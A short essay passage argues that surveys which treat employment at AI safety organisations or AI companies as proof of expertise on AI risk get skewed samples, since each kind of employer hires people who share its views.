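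Employers have a big advantage over official panels because they can give candidates a trial task, watch them work for months and dismiss them if the work is poor. The UN had to choose among 2,600 applicants whose work it had mostly never supervised. But employers are testing whether people are useful to them, not whether they are right about AI risk. A safety organisation has little reason to hire someone who thinks AI catastrophe is a fantasy, and an AI company has little reason to hire someone who wants it to shut down. If a survey accepts two years in such a job as proof of expertise, both hiring preferences will skew its sample.
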